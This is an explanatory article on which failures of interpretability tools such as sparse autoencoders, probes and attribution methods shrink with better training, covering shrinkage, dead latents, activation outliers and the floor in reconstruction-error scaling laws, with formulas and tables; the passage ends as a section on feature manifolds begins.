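# Which failures of interpretability tools shrink with better training, and which are structural

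## The three tools, and how to tell a fixable failure from a structural one

Interpretability research examines the inside of neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs. A language model such as GPT-2 turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and every layer computes a new list from the one before. Researchers call these lists activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record the activations, but interpreting them is harder because a single number often responds to several unrelated properties of the text.

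Researchers use three families of tools to make activations readable. Dictionary learning breaks an activation into a few recurring parts, without using labels. Probes test whether activations encode a property the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a text is in French. Attribution methods score how much each input or internal component contributed to an output.

All three tools fail in well-documented ways. Some failures shrank once researchers trained larger tools or changed the training procedure. Others follow from what the tool computes, and no amount of data will remove them. The two kinds can look alike, and researchers have mistaken at least one fixable failure for a permanent one.

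### Features, directions and superposition

Most of these tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each property of its input, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

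where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in that input, and $w_j$ is the direction that stands for it. The classic illustration comes from word vectors: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis probably does not cover everything. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures, though researchers still dispute how to interpret those circles.

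A space with $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented extra features using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. It works when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. With dense features, it represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

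Shi and colleagues work through a smaller example of the problems overlap causes. Three features lie in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to each other: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Features active (strength 1) | Activation | Dot products | Values read back |
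|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readout is exact because clipping removes the interference. With two active, the readout returns each at half strength, but a decoder that searched for the sparsest non-negative combination producing this activation would recover the correct values, 1, 1, 0. A researcher can therefore fix this failure by replacing the readout. With all three active, the activation is identical to that of an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart. This failure comes from how the features are stored, and it is rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active independently on one input in a hundred, all three are active together on one input in a million.

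### Dictionaries, probes and attribution scores

In a trained network nobody hands the researcher the directions $w_j$. Dictionary learning tries to estimate them from recorded activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

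The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the rule $\sigma$ keeps nearly all of its entries at zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder multiplies every active latent by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and the number that fire on a token is its sparsity, written L0 or, where a rule fixes it, $k$. Training minimises

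$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error, plus a penalty $S$ for using many latents, plus an optional extra term that usually serves to revive latents that have stopped firing. Researchers often report the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. Nothing in the loss refers to the network's true features. The hope is that a dictionary which rebuilds activations from few parts will settle on the parts the network itself uses.

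Five SAE variants recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and penalises the L1 norm, the sum of all latent activations, which discourages large activations as well as numerous ones. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled it up at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) applies the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly. The Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann, Nabeshima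 and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, which pushes general features into the early latents.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, while an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given.

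A probe is much simpler. The researcher collects activations with labels, say 1 for French text and 0 for anything else, and fits a direction $v$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that a linear map can extract the property from the activations. Whether the network makes any use of it is a separate matter.

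Attribution divides credit for a result among its causes. Where a quantity is a plain sum, each term's share is simply the term. Transcoders make part of a language model behave that way. In the version that Shi and colleagues set out, latent $i$ in one layer contributes

$$a_{i \to j} = z_i\, (d_i \cdot u_j)$$

to the input of an active latent $j$ in a later layer, where $z_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $u_j$ is the direction to which latent $j$ responds. The score covers only the direct path between the two latents, and it describes the transcoder, so it is only as good as the transcoder's imitation of the real layer. Scores for input words or pixels are harder to define, because everything between input and output is nonlinear and there are many defensible ways to share out the credit.

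### What "better training" can mean

The phrase covers three different things, and a failure may respond to one of them and ignore the others.

Scaling the tool means using more latents, data and compute without changing the procedure. These have to grow together. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge, so training every width on the same amount of data means comparing well-trained narrow dictionaries with undertrained wide ones.

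Improving the recipe means changing anything about the training except its size, such as the objective, activation rule, initialization, preprocessing, or choice of data. For example, moving from an L1 penalty to TopK changes the recipe.

Researchers can also change the network under study. Developers mostly do this for reasons unrelated to interpretability, by building larger models, and it can make interpretation harder. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same $k$, and that their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. Deliberate changes to make networks easier to interpret have had mixed results. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, widening a small classifier until it had a dimension for every class eliminated the overlap between directions. In another, splitting neurons into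 sparser sub-neurons made them less polysemantic and raised accuracy on logic tasks, though random splits did nearly as well. Adversarial training, which hardens a network against inputs designed to fool it, lowered one estimate of how many features share each dimension, while a different estimate of the feature count sometimes rose. Even a successful redesign would produce a new network, without making the one already in use any easier to interpret.

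### Four kinds of evidence

We call a failure structural when it remains at the optimum of the tool's objective or follows from the tool's definition. The label is relative to the objective, so a failure that is structural for an SAE with an L1 penalty can disappear under another loss.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses statistics to sort the causes of failure into four kinds. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, but the effect disappears once the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. The paper calls this first kind of problem estimation error. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible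 explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims.

More data reduces estimation error but not non-identifiability. The paper defines an interpretability task by the questions the explanation must answer, the set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences the researcher has agreed don't matter, such as the order of the latents. Expected error already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more can't make a task identifiable. The remedies are to permit fewer explanations or to ask questions that better distinguish between them, for instance by intervening on the network. Permitting more explanations can reduce misspecification, but it can only make identifiability harder to achieve. This is a reason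 to suspect that wider dictionaries will reduce some failures and worsen others.

To find out which cause is at work, researchers have four kinds of evidence.

A scaling curve is the most common. The researcher trains one recipe at several widths $n$ and fits the error with a formula such as

$$E(n) = a\, n^{-b} + e$$

The error keeps shrinking towards zero unless $e$ is positive, in which case the curve has a floor. Gao and colleagues did not at first see why there should be a floor, but added the constant because it substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. Such a floor is extrapolated beyond the largest dictionary trained, and it holds only for the training recipe used in the sweep. In the same fits, raising $k$ alone lowers the floor.

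A curve without a floor can also mislead, depending on what the vertical axis measures. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by scattering latents densely through the whole space. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the network. Reconstruction curves are therefore rather weak evidence about whether the latents match the network's features, even though they are good evidence about reconstruction.

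Changing the training recipe at fixed size gives sharper evidence in one direction. If a new objective removes a failure while width and sparsity stay the same, the failure was not inherent to SAEs. The best example is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Under standard training, absorption gets worse with width. On a test built around the first letters of words, the Matryoshka recipe cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at matched sparsity, though explained variance fell by two percentage points. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that simple changes in training can overcome problems once "thought to be fundamental barriers", and that other SAE problems might be easier to fix than they look.

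The result on absorption is strong, but the hope that better training will fix other failures has to be tested separately for each one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested objective does not guarantee that the same valuable features will reappear in another training run. One failed fix is also little proof that a failure is structural, since another training method may succeed.

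Comparisons between recipes are also easy to get wrong. JumpReLU has no parameter that sets L0 exactly, and the BatchTopK paper objects that an earlier evaluation therefore compared dictionaries with significantly different sparsity. Two groups have published opposite answers on whether transcoders match SAEs at equal sparsity, and both mention uneven tuning as a possible reason.

Synthetic tests are the only direct way to check whether a dictionary has found the right features, because the researcher chose the features. For the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues built a tree of features in 20 dimensions, in which a child feature could appear only together with its parent, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. In the plain SAE, the parent's latent did not activate whenever a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost exactly. Since both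 SAEs had the same width and the true features were known, the difference must come from the training objective.

The weakness of this approach is that the results depend on the artificial world chosen. Shi and colleagues report another synthetic study, with independently drawn directions and no hierarchy, in which TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting and Matryoshka recovered 0.03%. A recipe that assumes a hierarchy, as Matryoshka does, works well when there is one. Nobody knows how closely either world resembles a language model, and both assume the linear representation hypothesis. Board games are a compromise. A network trained on chess or Othello transcripts learns its own representation, and the list of board properties it should contain, though incomplete, comes from the rules of the game rather than from the researcher.

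A theorem can rule out every future recipe of a given type, which no experiment can do, but only if its assumptions hold. The collision in the three-feature example is a small theorem of this kind. It holds for every decoder, provided all three features can be active together at equal strength. In a network where that never happens, the theorem is still true, but the collision causes no errors.

The type of decoder matters just as much. When two features share a single line, one pointing left and one right, and each is active independently with probability $p$, the best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout that clips negative values explains a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks. A researcher who knew only the linear result might conclude that the features were lost. Guarantees of success also depend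 on conditions. Cui and colleagues analyzed SAE optima and found that these recover the true features only when the features are very sparse.

The usual mistake is to apply a theorem to a neighbouring problem. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between them must total at least $d(d-m)/m$, which gives 1.5 for three directions in a plane. Nobody has so far derived the floor in SAE scaling curves from this bound, and Shi and colleagues reject the inference that this unavoidable interference causes the floor. The bound limits how well a linear map can read back the values of features, whereas an SAE has a nonlinear encoder and the curves track its error in reconstructing activations.

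## Dictionary units that never fire or fire too weakly

Early SAEs had two faults that researchers have since tackled by changing how they train SAEs. Latents fired more weakly than the features they represented, a fault called shrinkage, and in wide dictionaries a large share of latents never fired.

### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

Consider an SAE with a single latent and an activation that contains a single feature, with strength $a$. Suppose the latent already points in exactly the right direction, so that training has only its strength $z$ left to set. With an L1 penalty the loss is

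$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0$$

Its derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so a latent that fires falls $\lambda/2$ short of $a$, the value that would reconstruct the activation perfectly. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value is $z = 0$, and the latent doesn't fire. Near perfect reconstruction, the squared error barely changes with $z$, while the penalty falls at a constant rate as $z$ gets smaller, so firing slightly too weakly always gives a lower loss than $z = a$.

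More data or compute can't fix this shortfall, because it is present at the minimum of the loss. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces it, but then more latents fire on each token. A longer decoder direction could make up the difference, but if its length were unconstrained, training could shrink both $z$ and the penalty towards zero and lengthen the direction to compensate. L1 recipes prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1 or by multiplying the penalty by the direction's length, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did.

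An L0 penalty costs $\lambda$ for each latent that fires, however strongly it fires. In the one-latent example the loss is then $a^2$ with the latent off and $(a - z)^2 + \lambda$ with it on. The best choice is to fire at full strength whenever $a^2 > \lambda$ and to stay off otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the two penalties give:

| True strength $a$ | Best $z$ under L1 | Best $z$ under L0 |
|---|---|---|
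| 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The L0 penalty drops more of the weak cases, but it leaves the rest at their true size.

JumpReLU SAEs use this penalty. A count doesn't change smoothly as a threshold moves, so they need an approximate gradient to learn their thresholds. TopK has no penalty, so nothing pulls the $k$ selected latents below full strength. Gated SAEs, another design from 2024, keep an L1 penalty but split the encoder in two. One part, where the penalty applies, selects which latents fire, and the other sets how strongly they fire. Wright and Sharkey proposed a smaller fix, which fits one scaling factor per latent. Judging by the table, this can only partly work, because raising 1.8 to 2.0 takes a factor of 1.11, while raising 0.3 to 0.5 takes 1.67.

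Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents on each token, then adjusted only the activation strengths to minimise reconstruction error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while the adjustments in TopK SAEs were smaller and had no consistent direction. So the penalty was holding activations down, but correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs. The L1 dictionaries probably also had worse directions or activated worse choices of latents. The gap widened as the dictionaries grew, so making an L1 SAE larger was no substitute for changing how it was trained.

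It is less clear which replacement is best, because each team ranked its own design first. Gao and colleagues found that TopK outperformed ReLU overall and was comparable to Gated at one width, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that JumpReLU gave the best reconstruction at a given sparsity on the language model Gemma 2 9B. The choice hardly affects shrinkage, since all three replacements remove the penalty on activation strengths.

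### Latents that stop firing

The gradient on a latent's decoder direction is proportional to how strongly the latent fires, and its encoder weights get a gradient only when the latent passes the activation rule. Both gradients are therefore zero on any token where the latent is off. If the latent is off on every token, its weights can't change, even if different weights would make it useful, and it will fire again only if something else in the SAE changes.

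In 2024, dead latents looked like a serious obstacle to wide dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2% of the latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The widest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many live ones (11.7 million against 2.7 million). These results alone could suggest that wide dictionaries run out of features to represent, but Templeton and colleagues thought better training might reduce the share of dead latents.

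Gao and colleagues published such a procedure within weeks. In their tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures. With two changes to training, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, by the same 10-million-token definition.

One change was tied initialization, which draws a random direction for each latent and uses it for both the encoder and the decoder, so the latent initially reads and writes the same direction. Training can then change the two directions separately. Gao and colleagues don't explain why this helps, but a plausible reason is that a latent with unrelated reading and writing directions mostly adds error when it fires, so gradient updates turn it off.

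The other change was the auxiliary loss, AuxK. During training it works as follows:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute the error of the ordinary reconstruction, $e = h - \hat h$.
3. Take the flagged latents with the largest values on this token, typically 512 of them, and decode them into an estimate $\hat e$ of that error.
4. Add $\alpha \|e - \hat e\|^2$ to the loss, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32.

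The dead latents now receive a gradient that pushes them towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct. This adds about 10% to the computation.

The figures of 90% and 7% come from different language models and different widths, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure the effect. A better comparison is an ablation on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents. With tied initialization, AuxK or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell during training. TopK isn't essential for keeping the number of dead latents low. Gao and colleagues also trained baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, reinitializing dead latents four times during training, and these had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

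AuxK still works well on newer models. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one vector. AuxK cut the average share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.41% at $k = 64$, and from 14.1% to about 2% at $k = 128$. These averages cover only three training runs, and results varied a lot between runs, but the drop at $k = 64$ is far larger than that variation.

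Dead latents are harder to eliminate in very sparse dictionaries. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with lower $k$ took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially at large widths, and some never did. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found the same problem at an average of 15 active latents. BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs kept dead latents despite the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents did fire occasionally, but too rarely to register in the counting window. An auxiliary loss adapted to the Matryoshka design reduced the number of dead latents, which again suggests a training problem.

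### Networks in which most latents start dead

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with the same width and sparsity on networks that process language, proteins, genomes and images. They could obtain an SAE with no dead latents for every language model, though these were small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, more than 70% of the latents died. In the worst cases, about three quarters or more of the latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

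The cause is a few activation dimensions in the affected layers that hold large values and barely change from one input to the next. (Massive activations, by contrast, are spikes on individual tokens.) Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it and fires whatever the input contains, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

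In general, if $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of latent $i$, its value before the activation rule is

$$w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (h - \mu)$$

The first term is a constant shift and the second varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size by $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With random initial weights, both terms are approximately normally distributed across latents, and the ratio of their spreads is $\gamma$. Over 100,000 inputs the varying term can be expected to reach about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent whose shift is more negative than that never becomes positive, which happens with probability

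$$P = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. TopK sets a higher bar, because a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input. For $k = 64$ and a width of 8,192, the probability of never doing so is about $\Phi(2.42 - 4.26/\gamma)$. These formulas give the following shares before any training:

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never among the top 64 |
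|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of its latents did start out dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.89 when "dead" meant never reaching the top $k$ and 0.82 when it meant never being positive. The formula predicts too many dead latents when activations have heavy tails, because an occasional extreme input turns on a latent that would stay off under a normal distribution.

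Training brings some of these latents back. Those that are positive but rank too low revive fairly quickly, because the dominant latents weaken. In experiments on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 steps. Latents that are always negative revive only after the SAE's bias, a learned offset that the SAE subtracts from the activation before encoding, absorbs the mean. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50–70% of the way to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead. More compute would presumably help eventually, but not within a practical budget.

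AuxK doesn't speed this up. It sets negative values to zero before decoding the dead latents, so a latent that is always negative gets no gradient from it either. AuxK does stop borderline latents from falling below zero while the dominant ones weaken. That is enough at moderate $\gamma$, but at high $\gamma$ most of the always-negative latents were negative from the start.

The remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero, which removes the constant shift before training begins and adds no computation at runtime. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% after training with AuxK. With centring, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

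The choice of centre affects how many units start out dead. A few tokens with enormous activations can pull the arithmetic mean away from typical activations. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, centring on the mean raised the initial share of dead units from 34.5% to 88.3%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled activations, reduced the share to zero.

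Centring has little effect on a second geometric problem, which arises when a few directions carry most of the variance. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most) carry 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those directions have the largest values on nearly every input and keep the others from firing. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every principal component has equal variance, fixes this as well. For each model, the table gives the share of latents that are dead at initialization in the layer where centring alone works least well.

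| Model | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 (protein structure) | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ESM3 (protein) | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Evo1 (genome) | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| GPT-2 (language) | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

For Evo1, about 58% of latents were still dead at the end of training with centring alone. A drawback of whitening is that it changes the reconstruction loss so that directions with almost no variance count as much as those with the most.

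The revived latents are useful as well as active. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one ESM3 latent that detected them well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100 of the concepts, while an uncentred one four times as wide, with 8,192 latents, covered 73.

These results weaken the case for the 2024 recipe less than they first appear to, because Gao and colleagues already initialized their bias at the geometric median, following earlier work at Anthropic. They did not single out this step as a way to prevent dead latents. Simon and colleagues show how AuxK performs without it.

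### How far the two problems are solved

The shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty is structural, but the problem is solved because the objectives that replaced the L1 loss don't cause it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used one of these objectives for a major release, *Gemma Scope 2*, training JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty on every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Cui and colleagues' theorem covers a different problem, in which features shrink when they are not sparse enough, and changing the penalty may not fix it.

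The problem of dead latents is mostly solved, but the right treatment depends on the cause, and poorly chosen settings can bring them back. A strong enough L1 penalty left about 80% of the latents dead in an SAE trained on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, even with a centred start. The share of dead latents also means little unless the sparsity is reported with it, because an SAE can have few dead latents and still miss its sparsity target. Centred JumpReLU SAEs trained on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active at once when the target was 64.

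There is little evidence on how many latents are dead in the largest current dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with about a million latents and plots how often latents fire, but it doesn't report the share that are dead. It uses tied initialization, starts its biases at zero, and describes no loss term for reviving latents. This setup should do little harm if the Gemma 3 activations have a low $\gamma$. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a small individual release with 16,384 latents, reports no dead latents, but they were never the main worry at that width. Before training a wide dictionary on an unfamiliar network, researchers can measure $\gamma$ and the spread of variance on a sample of activations to choose between centring and whitening.

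## Reconstruction error that levels off as dictionaries grow

Even when all of an SAE's latents are alive and firing at full strength, it doesn't reconstruct its activations exactly. Widening the dictionary shrinks the error, but each extra latent helps less than the last, and in the published fits the error approaches a level well above zero.

### The scaling law for GPT-4

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths and sparsities on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. They trained each until its error stopped improving and fitted the results with a joint law in width $n$ and sparsity $k$:

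$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second doesn't contain $n$ at all, so it is the floor.

$L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so an $L$ of 0.20 means that the reconstruction misses 20% of the variance. When one direction dominates the variance, a low $L$ can hide large errors in the other directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

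For $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.466, and the law reduces to

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.1626} + 0.199$$

At 131,072 latents, the term that shrinks with dictionary size is 0.220 and the floor is 0.199, for a total error of 0.42. At 16.8 million latents, the first term falls to 0.100 and the total to 0.30. A dictionary 128 times wider therefore recovers 12 percentage points of variance, and the floor accounts for about two thirds of the remaining error. Halving the part above the floor takes $2^{1/0.1626} \approx 71$ times as many latents, so reducing the error from 0.30 to 0.25 would take about 1.2 billion latents.

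The same calculation for other sparsities gives:

| Active latents $k$ | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million | Floor | Extra width to halve the part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 180× |
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 71× |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 37× |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 23× |

Increasing $k$, the number of latents allowed to fire, makes extra width much more effective, but each doubling of $k$ lowers the floor by only about 6%. The law can't hold for large $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends start to bend at around $k = 256$.

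The errors at 16.8 million latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size, but they ran out of compute before it converged and left it out of the fit. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If that trend continued, 71 times as many latents would need about 16 times as many tokens. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of latents, so the whole run would take around 1,100 times the compute.

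Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, without waiting for convergence. That curve also follows a power law and needed a floor to fit well. They gave it less weight because researchers train SAEs to get the latents, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error just by having more latents to choose from.

### What the missing variance costs the language model

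It is hard to tell from an FVU of 0.30 how much of the model's behaviour the reconstruction preserves. Researchers test this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

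The same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero. But zeroing a whole layer's activation ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison with compute is more informative, and it explains why researchers who trace circuits through SAEs have to include the unexplained part as separate error nodes.

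At a fixed sparsity, the extra prediction loss falls smoothly as reconstruction error falls, so if reconstruction error levels off, the extra loss should nearly level off too. The relation differs between designs, though. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs added less prediction loss than other designs with the same reconstruction error, so two dictionaries with equal error can miss different information.

### Linear and nonlinear error

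Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the missing part itself. They used hundreds of public SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B. For each activation $h$ they took the error $e = h - \hat h$ and fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$e = Bh + r$$

They call $Bh$ the linear error and the remainder $r$ the nonlinear error. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. It predicted less for wider dictionaries.

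The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear probe on the activation explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared norm across SAEs, and over 90% in many cases. Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features that the dictionary lacks, and each feature $i$ is either off or on at strength $s_i$. The squared norm of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features that are on. If the features already in the dictionary are perpendicular to the missing ones, the dot product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$, equals that sum. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is imperfect.

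Some features are certainly missing. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary.

In middle layers of both Gemma models, wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error. At a fixed sparsity, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the width grew more than tenfold, and it hardly changed even on individual tokens. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, it seemed to shrink somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to judge by. More active latents reduced it in every case they examined.

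Engels and colleagues then extrapolated both trends. The fitted curve for the total error levelled off above the horizontal line for the nonlinear error, which would leave some linear error even in an enormous dictionary. They explain this with a three-part model of the error:

- features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, which get fewer as it widens;
- a dense component of the activation that no small set of directions can express, which would remain as linear error;
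- mistakes that the SAE itself introduces, for instance by giving a latent the wrong strength, which would appear mostly as nonlinear error.

They tested whether the split can separate the dense component from the introduced error by using SAE reconstructions as artificial activations and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with noise added to the activation, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with noise added to the reconstruction. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, even without noise. So the split depends on how features are arranged, and the labels "dense" and "introduced" are still hypotheses for real activations.

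Training a new SAE on each part of the error gives more direct evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts differ. For one Gemma SAE, the new SAE trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest. Both parts harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

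Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. First, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that picks the active latents separately for each input. This reduced the total FVU by 3–5%, so the one-pass encoder does lose some accuracy, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They then fitted a linear map from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model to the error in the current layer. The SAE outputs from individual components predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total. That may help someone tracing a circuit, but most of the error was still unexplained.

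### Features that take more than one latent

If much of the linear error comes from missing features, a wider dictionary should capture them, as long as the new latents represent new features. They may not when some features are feature manifolds, which have several dimensions, like the days of the week arranged on a circle.

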